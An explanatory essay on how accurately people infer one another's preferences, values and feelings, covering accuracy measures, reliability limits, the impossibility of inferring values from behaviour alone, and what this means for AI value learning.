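# How accurately people infer one another's values, and what that benchmark means for AI

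## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is scored

Interpersonal accuracy is how correctly one person infers another's thoughts, feelings, preferences, values or intentions. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the 1940s, and economists and medical researchers have since studied it too. In most of these studies, one person guesses something about another, and the researcher finds out the answer some other way, usually by asking the person being judged. The score measures how well the guess and the answer agree.

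*An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy* (Pollmann and Scheibehenne, 2015) uses one of the simplest versions of the design. Dutch newlyweds filled out questionnaires at home while a research assistant made sure that they did not confer. One page was a menu of twelve restaurant dishes, including grilled scampi in garlic chili sauce. Each spouse marked the dishes they would order, and later marked the dishes they thought the other would order. A wife who picks the scampi for her husband is right if he picked it for himself.

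The wife here is the judge, the person who makes the inference. Her husband is the target, the person whose preferences she infers. His own mark on the menu is the criterion, whatever the researcher scores the inference against.

Guessing which dish someone would choose means inferring a preference, which is a ranking of particular options such as dishes, films or medical treatments. Values are broader and change more slowly. They are a person's lasting priorities among general aims such as security, achievement or the welfare of others, and they settle few particular choices. Even a man who puts security above nearly everything might order almost any dish on the menu. Thoughts and feelings may last only seconds. Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how well a judge infers the specific thoughts and feelings a target reports having had at given moments. An intention is what the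 target means to do, and targets often have a motive to hide it. Accuracy in inferring any one of these is weak evidence of accuracy in inferring the others. The wife might get all twelve dishes right and not know that her husband would turn down a promotion to stay near his parents.

Judges go by different names in different lines of research. A surrogate makes treatment decisions for a patient who cannot make them. An informant knows the target and rates the target's values or traits on a questionnaire. An overseer is responsible for judging whether an AI system can be trusted, so the target is a machine. The judge can also be a machine. A digital twin is a language model that researchers give one person's past answers or interview to predict that person's further answers. Human judges who have little information often rely on projection, which means using their own preferences or values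 as an estimate of someone else's.

### When the target's own report is wrong

The husband's mark on the menu is a good criterion only if he would actually order the scampi. For a passing thought, there is hardly any criterion except the target's own report, since nobody else has access to the thought. But reports can be inaccurate. The menu had no box for "don't mind", so some people had to state a preference they may not have had, and Pollmann and Scheibehenne acknowledge that this adds noise. People also describe themselves as they would like to be. A target who is hiding an intention will misreport it on purpose, so the criterion then has to be something else, such as what the target later does.

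Personality researchers partly remedy this by combining self-ratings with ratings from people who know the person. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood*, had 547 students meet one another in pairs for two or three minutes and rate one another's personalities. They compared these ratings both with each student's self-ratings and with the average of those self-ratings and ratings from friends, relatives or partners whom the student had named. Earlier research had found that the combination predicts behavior in a first meeting better than self-ratings or outside ratings alone.

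It is less clear how well the remedy would work for values. Friends can see whether someone is talkative, but they may know whether he cares more about achievement than security mainly because he has told them. In that case, their ratings repeat any mistakes he makes about himself. A low score could therefore mean either that the judge misread the target or that the judge was right and the target was wrong about himself.

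### Hit rates and base rates

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of a judge's inferences that match the criterion. If the wife is right about nine of the twelve dishes, her hit rate is 75%. Where the answers are numbers, researchers may give partial credit for near misses. In *Twin-2K-500*, a data set for building digital twins of about 2,000 people, Toubia and colleagues (2025) divide the distance between the predicted and real answers by the range of possible answers, then subtract the result from 1. This measure is generous, because a judge who always answers with the midpoint of the scale is never off by more than half the range and so always scores at least 50%.

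Whether 75% is impressive depends on the base rate, which is how common an answer is in the population. The more common the answer, the more often a judge who knows nothing about the target could be right by giving it. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports that on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, random guessing was right 35% of the time and the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time.

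Base rates can also make a judge look more perceptive about one kind of thing than another. Pollmann and Scheibehenne illustrate this with an invented pair, Ann and Betty. Ann likes 90 dishes out of 100. Betty knows nothing about Ann's tastes, only that people like most dishes, so she picks 60 dishes at random and predicts that Ann will like those and dislike the other 40. On average, 54 of the 60 predicted likes will be right, since Ann likes nine dishes in ten, and 4 of the 40 predicted dislikes will be right. Betty has then identified 60% of Ann's 90 likes and 40% of her 10 dislikes. She seems to understand Ann's likes better than her dislikes, even though she chose the dishes at random.

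Their correction is the observed-to-expected ratio, which compares the judge's hits with the hits that guessing would bring:

expected correct likes = predicted likes × actual likes ÷ all items

observed-to-expected ratio = correct likes ÷ expected correct likes

Dislikes are scored the same way. Betty's expected correct likes are 60 × 90 ÷ 100 = 54 and her expected correct dislikes are 40 × 10 ÷ 100 = 4, so both ratios are 1, the value for guessing. A ratio of 2 would mean twice as many hits as expected from guessing.

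| What Betty does | Correct likes (of 90) | Correct dislikes (of 10) | Hit rate | Ratio for likes | Ratio for dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 60 likes at random | 54 | 4 | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Picks 60 likes with a little knowledge of Ann | 57 | 7 | 64% | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| Predicts that Ann likes everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 1.00 | undefined |
| Knows all of Ann's tastes | 90 | 10 | 100% | 1.11 | 10.00 |

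If Betty says yes to every dish, she is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about Ann, while a Betty who has learned something about Ann is right 64% of the time. Comparing only their hit rates would wrongly rank the first Betty above the second.

The ratio is also flawed. Betty's slight knowledge brings her three extra correct likes and three extra correct dislikes. These gains are always equal when the numbers of predicted and actual likes are fixed, because each liked dish she correctly adds to her list of likes displaces a disliked one. Three extra hits are a small addition to 54 expected hits but a large addition to 4. Any judge who does better than chance will therefore have a higher ratio for whichever answer has fewer expected hits, usually the rarer one, regardless of what the judge has paid attention to. This is a reason for caution about Pollmann and Scheibehenne's conclusion,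 from real couples, that partners have more specific knowledge of each other's rare preferences.

### Correlations

When judges give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when predictions and answers rise and fall together. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* explains that the same data can yield two correlations. Correlating across targets on one trait tests whether the judge knows that target A is more agreeable than target B, while correlating across traits for one target tests whether the judge knows that A is more agreeable than extraverted.

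The choice of accuracy measure matters a good deal for values. It is easy to know that someone cares more about their family's safety than about power, because that is true of so many people, but harder to know that they care more about safety than their neighbor does. A judge who rates everyone two points too high can still have a perfect correlation with the correct answers, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the predictions are close to those answers.

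### Cronbach's objection to single scores

In 1949 the psychologist Rosalind Dymond published a test of empathy. After a short time together, two people rated themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence and sense of humor. Each then estimated the other's self-ratings and the ratings the other had given them. The closer these estimates were to the actual ratings, the higher the empathy score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* explains that people could score well on this test with no insight into the other person. Someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident will do well with a Harvard graduate if that prejudice happens to be true. Two people who check the midpoint of every scale will also score as highly empathic.

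The psychologist Lee Cronbach worked out the algebra behind such cases. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that he turned into a journal article in 1955, starts from a judge who predicts how a number of targets will answer a number of items. Write x for a target's answer and y for the judge's prediction of it. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over everything, x̄ₜ and ȳₜ the averages for one target, and x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ the averages for one item. Then every error breaks into four parts:

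y − x = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳₜ − ȳ) − (x̄ₜ − x̄)] + [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)] + [(y − ȳₜ − ȳᵢ + ȳ) − (x − x̄ₜ − x̄ᵢ + x̄)]

- Elevation is the error about how high answers run overall.
- Differential elevation is the error about how high this target's answers run compared with other people's.
- Stereotype accuracy is the error about how popular this item is compared with other items.
- Differential accuracy is the error about this target on this item, after the other three are out of the way.

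In an invented example, people rate dishes from 1 to 7. The average rating is 4, Tom's average is 5, the scampi's average is 4.5, and Tom gives the scampi a 7. The judge expected an overall average of 4.5, an average of 5 from Tom, an average of 5 for the scampi, and a 6 from Tom for the scampi. Her prediction of Tom's scampi rating is one point too low. The four parts of that error are +0.5 for the overall average, −0.5 for how far Tom's average is above it, 0 for how far the scampi's average is above it, and −1 for how much Tom likes scampi beyond what those averages predict. The first two cancel and the third is zero, so her whole error comes from underestimating how much Tom in particular likes scampi.

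A good total score can come from any mixture of these parts. Cronbach discussed a study in which group leaders were better than other members at predicting what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. The leaders may have understood their groups, or they may only have used the right part of the percentage scale. In another experiment, judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates had a mean correlation of .73 with the real figures, and the poorest judges' had .56. After the experimenters told the judges how hard a few of the items were for people in general, the gap nearly closed, with correlations of .77 for the best judges and .73 for the poorest.

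Cronbach also applied his method to eight job candidates who had interviewed one another, though he considered the sample too small to generalize from. Some candidates had consistently better differential accuracy scores than others (reliability of .73 across items), mostly because candidates differed consistently in how widely they spread their predictions (.79). Their ability to tell which person stood higher on an item was hardly consistent at all (.18).

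A judge with some insight into how people differ can still do worse than one who guesses the average for everyone, if her guesses vary too widely. Suppose a teacher estimates her pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16 points. She has the class average right, and her estimates correlate .40 with the truth. If she spreads her estimates as widely as the real scores, her typical (root-mean-square) error is about 17.5 points. If she gives every pupil the class average, it is 16. Her error is smallest, about 14.7 points, if she shrinks the spread of her estimates to .40 × 16 = 6.4 points. The correlation is .40 whether she spreads her estimates widely or narrowly, so it can't show whether they are more accurate than the class average. Cronbach concluded that a judge with inadequate evidence "should treat people as if they were very nearly alike".

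Later researchers reduced the four parts to a simpler split between knowing people in general and knowing a particular person. Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, explain it with an imaginary man named Tim, who scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly on scales from 0 to 9. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Tim's distinctive profile is his difference from that average, which makes him 2 points lazier, 1 point more self-assured and 1 point less friendly. A judge who describes Tim as more friendly than lazy is right, but the same description would fit almost anyone. Normative accuracy is the match between the judge's impression and the average person's profile. Distinctive accuracy is accuracy about how the target differs from the average person.

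Normative accuracy can be much higher than distinctive accuracy. After their short meetings, the students in Tissera and colleagues' study gave ratings that followed the average profile with a slope of 0.82 and the target's own departures from it with a slope of 0.09. If a target rated himself a point above average on some trait, strangers rated him about a tenth of a point higher for it. With the combined criterion of self-ratings and outside ratings, the distinctive slope was 0.12, though that analysis also separated out the general favorability of the ratings, so the better criterion may not account for all of the difference. Not all of the 0.82 reflects knowledge, because the average profile is flattering and a judge who is merely being kind will match it. Normative and distinctive accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* (Biesanz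 and Human, 2010) tested a theory that predicts this for people who are trying hard to be accurate.

### The reliability limit

Even a judge with perfect insight will sometimes be wrong, because the people being judged do not always give the same answer twice. This inconsistency sets a bound on measurable accuracy, called the reliability limit. When Park and colleagues repeated their questions after two weeks, participants matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Some mismatches came from measurement error, some from participants who were unsure to begin with, and some from real change.

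For correlations there is a standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge's ratings × reliability of the target's answers)

Reliability can be the correlation between two rounds of the same measurement. In a worked case from *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, both reliabilities are .73, so even a perfect true correlation would appear as .73. Researchers also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The meta-analysis's observed correlation of .70 becomes .96 with reliabilities of .73, and .83 with an alternative estimate of .84.

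That is a wide spread for one observed number, and it can be much wider. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was .80 and the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Measurement error also doesn't always lower a correlation, as Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012) warn in *The Assumption of a Reliable Instrument and Other Pitfalls to Avoid*. Spearman's correction holds for uncorrelated errors, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* gives different formulas for correlated ones. Errors may well be correlated between people who know each other. If a man falsely tells both his wife and the questionnaire that he loves opera, her inference and his report share an error that makes them agree more closely.

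If the judge is perfectly consistent and only the targets' answers vary, with a reliability of .73, the highest possible correlation between the judge's ratings and those answers is √.73, or about .85. Because this limit is above .73, a judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with themselves.

A judge's hit rate can also exceed the target's own consistency. Suppose a target has a stable preference between two options but misreports it 10% of the time, at random. He gives the same answer on two occasions if he is right both times (.9 × .9 = .81) or wrong both times (.1 × .1 = .01), so he repeats himself 82% of the time. A judge who knows his true preference matches any given answer 90% of the time, which is about 110% of the supposed maximum of 82%.

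Researchers nonetheless divide accuracy by test-retest consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) gives the accuracy of the Twin-2K-500 twins as 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human test-retest benchmark, which Toubia and colleagues had measured at 81.72%. This ratio is useful for comparing tasks on which people are more or less consistent, but it is not a percentage of the highest possible accuracy. Nor does a score of zero represent knowing nothing about the individuals being judged. A judge with no such knowledge who gave the most common answer to every General Social Survey question would score 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or about 75%.

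Yes-or-no questions allow a better conversion. If targets repeat their answers with probability c, a judge who knows every true preference has an expected hit rate of (1 + √(2c − 1)) ÷ 2, which is .90 when c = .82. This holds only if the errors in targets' answers are random, independent and equally common for both answers. If a target's preference changes over two weeks and he reports it correctly each time, a judge who knows his preference on each occasion can score 100% even though his answers are inconsistent. A target who always falsely claims to love opera is perfectly consistent, but a judge who knows the truth about him will be marked wrong every time.

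### Three things called a ceiling

The word "ceiling" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean average human accuracy, the best human accuracy, or the limit set by the target's own inconsistency. Researchers usually use average human accuracy on an inference task as the human benchmark for machines, but it is not an upper limit, because roughly half of the human judges will normally score above it.

The best human accuracy is hard to measure because the top scorer in any group has probably also been lucky. Suppose that 100 judges each answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and every judge has a true accuracy of 60%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right, a score of at least 85%. Only a second test with new questions would show whether the top scorer is more accurate than the others. According to Borkenau and Leising, people seem to differ little in distinctive accuracy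 when they judge personality, and the search for the attributes of good judges has not produced results that replicate.

The limit that inconsistency places on accuracy applies to both human and machine judges, and it can be far higher than the accuracy people achieve. A machine that is more accurate than the average person, or even the best person, may therefore still miss most of what distinguishes one target from another.

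## What behaviour alone can reveal about values

A judge who knew exactly what a target would do in every situation he could face might still not know what he values. People act against their own values through error, habit and haste, and even a complete record of the target's actions would not show which ones were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Their description of a person has three parts. Her policy is what she would do in each situation. Her reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much she wants it, so it stands for her preferences or values. Her planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her intelligence, her biases and her lapses. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if

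planner(reward function) = policy

A judge who watches behavior learns the policy at best, and has to work out both terms on the left.

A woman who loses at chess may want to win but play badly. She may want to lose, perhaps to please a nephew, and play skilfully to that end. Or she may not care about the result and move out of habit. All three accounts fit every move, and watching more games would not settle which is right. If she captures a queen that her opponent left unprotected, most people would conclude that she is trying to win, but a player who wants to lose and is confused about how to do it would make the same capture. If she says that she wanted to win, her statement is more behaviour that any account of how she turns goals into actions must explain.

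Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning reward functions into policies) produces that policy from that reward function. For example, the planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy. Behavior therefore can't rule out any set of values unless the judge first restricts which planners are believable. They also draw on an earlier proof that when the reward function is unknown, anything a machine does on the person's behalf will, under some reward function, fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

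Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless; for example, doubling all of a person's rewards changes none of her decisions. Other uncertainty disappears if the judge can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. With an irrational person, new environments may not help, because the judge can explain whatever she does in them with different sets of rewards by changing the assumed planner, which is the process that turns her rewards into actions.

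### Whether simplicity picks out the right values

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that a player wants to lose but keeps blundering into good moves sounds contrived, so this preference would seem to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether simplicity can rule out such theories, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

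Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can be turned into a program for it with a little extra code that applies the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines can also turn that shortest program into absurd pairs. In one, the reward is always zero and the planner simply outputs the policy, like the chess player who doesn't care. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever move she makes and 0 for all others, so all she wants is to make exactly those moves. These absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits the policy can be.

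Reversing the sign of both parts of the correct pair produces a more troubling one. The player who wants to win and plays badly becomes a player who wants to lose and does it well. The two minus signs cancel, so her moves are the same, and the program is hardly any longer. A machine that inferred the reversed pair and tried to help her would work against everything she wants.

These proofs hold for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable programming languages, in which the steps that build the absurd pairs are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is longer than the absurd ones, and they give several reasons. The correct pair has to contain the exact strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices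 are rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

None of this is strong evidence for the conjecture. If the behaviour really does come from a mind that has wants and plans around them, the correct pair could be enormously complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. Every absurd pair would then contain the correct one inside its program for the policy, plus a few wasted lines. Those lines could matter a great deal, because in the usual formal version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss this way. Whether it is a few bits longer or shorter than the correct pair may depend only on whether the programming language describes planners as maximising rewards or minimising costs. It is also doubtful that a brain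 contains a separate set of wants that the shortest program would include.

The theorem covers only behavior, and a judge might learn more from how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he looks so confident. Someone who could read her mental procedure could tell whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided they knew which part of the procedure represented the cards. Response times reveal much less about the process. In *It's not all about choices*, 46 participants observed other people dividing money and could learn their preferences even when they saw only how long each decision took. Even this requires an assumption about the planner, for example that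 people decide slowly when two options are close in value.

### How people infer goals and preferences

People read one another's goals all the time, so they must be making some such assumption. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people expect others to pursue their goals fairly efficiently, and reason backward from what they see. The judge starts with some idea of how likely each goal is. For each goal, she works out how probable the observed actions would be if the target were pursuing it with occasional errors. She then combines the two with Bayes' rule:

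P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, apply the same idea to single choices. In their worked example, a person chooses candy X over candies A and B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to her, and before seeing the choice the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that any given candy is worth 2. The judge also assumes that the person's chance of picking a candy is proportional to e raised to the power of its worth, so she usually picks what she likes but sometimes doesn't. Averaged over the possible values of A and B, she would pick X 46.3% of the time if it is worth 2 to her and 24.7% of the time if it is worth 1. The chance that X is worth 2 therefore becomes

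0.4 × 0.463 ÷ (0.4 × 0.463 + 0.6 × 0.247) = 0.56

The first row of the table shows this example. The other rows repeat the calculation for judges who make different assumptions about how she chooses.

| Judge's assumption about the person | Chance of picking X if it is worth 2 | Chance of picking X if it is worth 1 | Judge's belief that X is worth 2, after seeing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to pick what she likes most | 46% | 25% | 56% |
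| Picks at random | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| Tends to pick what she likes least | 21% | 41% | 25% |

All three judges saw the same choice and made no arithmetical errors. Their conclusions differ only because they assumed different planners.

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot, described as an alien, moving through simple mazes toward one of three marked goals. Each time the dot paused, people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people thought B less likely, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. Their average ratings correlated .97 with a model in which the dot plans its route and occasionally changes its goal, and .96 with a much cruder rule that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved toward. The model and the rule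 gave different predictions mainly on a few trials where the last moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was informative, and on those trials people used the earlier path. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path before judging the dot's goal at earlier moments, and the correlations were .95 for the model and .91 for the crude rule.

Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to order cards showing 47 choices by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy X. The model's ordering had a rank correlation of .98 with the students' average ordering. When electric shocks replaced the candy and students judged who tolerated shock X best, the correlation was .90. The students agreed less with one another about shocks, and a rule based on a single feature of the choices fitted the judgments of 21 of the 39 students whose data the researchers kept better than the model did. In another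 experiment, 30 people took a repeated choice as stronger evidence of a preference than the same choice made once. They evidently allowed for some inconsistency, because someone who always picked her favorite would make the same choice every time, and repeating it would add no evidence.

These correlations measure how well a model predicts people's inferences, not how accurate those inferences are. The people who chose the candy were hypothetical, so nobody could ask them whether they liked X. Baker and colleagues likewise compared the ratings with the model's predictions and did not score them as right or wrong. If the person in the example had been choosing candy for a friend, people who didn't know this would have misread her choice, but the model would have predicted their inferences just as well.

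### The principle of charity

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson found the same problem in language. Suppose an interpreter meets a speaker whose language she doesn't know. She needs to know what he believes to work out what his words mean, but she has to understand his words to find out what he believes. Davidson's answer, developed from the work of W. V. Quine, was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and, judged by her own beliefs, mostly right about the world. If he utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, she takes the sentence to mean "It is raining", because she assumes that he notices rain.

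Davidson argued that an interpreter has to be charitable, because otherwise she would have no grounds for thinking that the speaker had beliefs at all. But when she judges someone's values, the standards of good sense she applies are her own, so charity can easily turn into projection, and she may explain away values that really are strange.

It is also unclear what a judge of values could be right or wrong about. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and reward function reasonable if they agree with human judgments about rationality. This definition makes human judgment part of the criterion, and human judgment can hardly be tested against itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as a rational agent, avoids this problem because its purpose is to predict behaviour, and predictions can fail. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts it with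 a stance that people take to find out what someone wants and then satisfy it. Correctly predicting a person's behaviour is not enough to show an understanding of what that person wants.

### Matching people and doing better than people

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" problem, but he thinks it is still unsolved.

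Machine learning normally rewards accurate prediction, but a perfectly accurate model of the chess player would lose exactly as she does. To play better on her behalf, a machine has to identify which of her moves were mistakes, and predicting her moves more accurately won't do that. Christiano therefore regards the model of human error as the main part of the task. He expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behavior, because people are not rational agents with a little random noise added.

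His argument is about actions, but it also applies to inferences about other people. A machine that learns to reproduce human judges' guesses can match the judges. It may do somewhat better than a typical judge, because training on many people averages out their individual errors, but it will keep the errors they share. A machine that learns from targets' own answers doesn't have this limit. It needs no theory of human error to predict those answers better than any human judge, but it does need one to work out when the answers are wrong, as when a man who always claims to love opera is actually bored by it.

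Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. The largest published success is in such a domain. Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of methods for inferring rewards from behavior, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that drivers know roughly how to get where they are going, but much less safe to assume that people choose careers or governments that well. Christiano doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

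### How much further assumptions help

Even when a judge knows an expert's planner, or way of choosing, different reward functions can produce the same behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of such functions. For example, suppose a chess player received a bonus for reaching a strong position and lost it on her next move. Her best moves would be the same as without the bonus, so a judge could not tell from any amount of her play whether she cares about the position itself. To narrow the family down, the judge has to restrict the form rewards can take.

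The kind of mistakes a target makes also affects how much a judge can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the judge assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, she can learn which option is best for him, but she isn't guaranteed to learn how strongly he prefers it. She can learn more if she assumes that he keeps making mistakes in a known pattern, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Suppose he settles into choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%. Under the rule from the candy example, thrillers are worth about 1 point more to him. If he is twice as sensitive to differences in worth as that rule assumes, the gap is only half a point, and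 the judge can't tell which is true from his choices between the two genres.

Behaviour can rule out some assumptions about how a person chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities that a person's actions satisfy exactly when they could come from someone who makes the best choices she can, given that attention takes effort. If her actions violate the inequalities, that account of her is wrong. Otherwise, the judge is left with a range of possible preferences, and of how much effort attention takes her, with no way to choose among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model of choice before the inferred rewards become wrong. To use these conditions, a judge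 needs some idea of how real people depart from the model.

Other researchers try to model the mistakes directly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes that when language models learn from people's comparisons of two outputs, a comparison should get less weight if a cognitive bias is likely to have distorted it, though someone still has to decide what counts as a bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning the link between wants and actions from agents whose rewards the researchers already know. For example, researchers could pay some chess players to win and others to lose, and record how each group plays. They could then compare the woman's game with both sets of records to infer whether she was trying to win or lose, as long as she makes the same kinds of mistakes without pay as the paid players do.

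## Laboratory studies of thoughts and feelings

The people who judged the moving dot and the candy choices could not be right or wrong, because no real target had answered the question. In 1990 the social psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues published a procedure for measuring accuracy. Judges guess what a real person was thinking or feeling at particular moments in a conversation, and researchers score the guesses by comparing them with that person's own account.

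### Ickes's procedure

In the procedure Ickes described in an interview with Adrian Bye, a researcher first films two people talking. The two then go to separate rooms, each with a copy of the tape. They stop it wherever they distinctly had a thought or feeling during the conversation and write down what it was. These notes are the criterion for accuracy. Both people then watch the tape again. This time it stops at the moments the other person marked, and they write down their best guess at what the other was thinking or feeling, so each person serves as both a target and a judge.

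Raters compare each guess with the target's own note. They usually give 0 points if the content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. Then

empathic accuracy = 100 × points earned ÷ most points possible

*Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) gives an example of how guesses are scored. Two students were arguing about which movies of the past ten years had been most influential, and one later reported feeling "BORED!" at one moment. Judges earned no points for guessing that the student was interested, 1 point for guessing calm with no emotion, and 2 points for guessing uninterested, bored and uncomfortable.

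The test had 16 such moments, worth 32 points, and the 197 student judges averaged 6.87 points, or 21 out of 100. A judge could earn 7 points by getting three moments fully right and a fourth half right, or by getting seven half right, so the average doesn't show how often judges were right. The two raters' total scores correlated .86, so they applied the scale in much the same way, but whether "calm" deserves half the credit for "bored" is a matter of opinion.

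When judge and target have talked to each other, a high score may come from a perceptive judge or from a target who is easy to read. To compare judges fairly, researchers often show them all the same films. In 1995 Marangoni and colleagues used films of three clients in psychotherapy sessions, with 30 reported thoughts and feelings for each client. Hall and Schmid Mast also used a standard film. Judges who watch a film can't steer the conversation or ask what the target means.

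Levenson and Ruef introduced a different method in 1992. The target watches the film while moving a dial or slider to show how negative or positive he felt from moment to moment, and the judge does the same for the target. In one Israeli set of films, the slider runs from 0 to 100 and a computer records its position every half second. The score is often the correlation between the two series, so a judge loses nothing for ratings that are too high throughout. The method also doesn't measure what the feeling is about. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes a woman in a bar who feels good, either because a hard day at work is over or because the person next to her is flirting with her. A judge with a slider would score the same either way.

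The psychologist Karyn Lewis measured both kinds of accuracy in 2014 and found that the scores were uncorrelated, so a finding from one method may not hold for the other. *A scoping review of empathic accuracy* covers 172 studies published up to September 2022 that used either method. The studies differ widely in how people interact, what they talk about and how researchers calculate accuracy. Few report preregistration (publicly recording the study plan in advance), shared data or a planned sample size.

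### How high people score

In the interview with Bye, Ickes put the average score at about 20 for strangers in a first conversation and about 30 for close friends, with married couples scoring about the same as friends or slightly higher. He put the baseline at only about 5, which is what people would score from the conversation's general theme and stereotypes alone. The highest individual scores seem to be around 60. This was his own summary of the research, and he did not say which samples the averages came from, so they are best treated as rules of thumb.

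Hall and Schmid Mast's average of 21 matches his figure for strangers partly by luck, because many of their judges had only a transcript or a silent film. The 21 judges who saw the full film and received the standard instructions averaged 28. Hodges and Kezer found an average of only 9 when 326 White American students watched interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East. Their raters used a stricter scale, on which a guess earned full marks only if it captured everything in the report and got nothing wrong. Some of the thoughts were also nearly impossible to guess. While one man was saying that he didn't like to describe himself, he was thinking about an idea he had recently had, "don't follow yourself".

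The baseline, which researchers estimate by scoring real guesses against the wrong moments, varies even more. Hall and Schmid Mast did this with the answers of 17 judges and got 1.89 points out of 32, or 6 out of 100, close to Ickes's figure. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues found much higher baselines. They showed 161 students interviews with women who had recently had their first child, and the students averaged 24. The average was 20 when the researchers paired guesses about a woman with other thoughts she had reported, and still 17 when they paired them with a different woman's thoughts.

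This is probably because all the women were talking about the same experience. A guess that a new mother is tired and loves her baby will be roughly right for many mothers at many moments. So two studies with similar averages, 21 and 24, can measure quite different things. The first group of judges beat their baseline by about 15 points and the second by as little as 4. The 4-point gap is itself uncertain, because the baseline came from 192 mismatched pairs whose scores varied widely. Lewis and colleagues concluded that their judges were accurate mostly because they knew about new mothers in general, and that they showed little distinctive accuracy about what a particular woman was thinking at a particular time.

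Ickes suggested two reasons why scores seem to stop at around 60. People don't say everything on their minds, and evolution may have favored limited accuracy, because parents who were perfectly aware of everyone's needs might give away resources their own children needed. He said he didn't know how anyone could test the second idea. That idea also assumes that people who know what others need will want to provide it. But scores above 60 may be rare even if nothing in human nature rules them out. The standard deviation of Hall and Schmid Mast's scores was about 10 on the 100-point scale, which puts a score of 60 almost four standard deviations above the mean.

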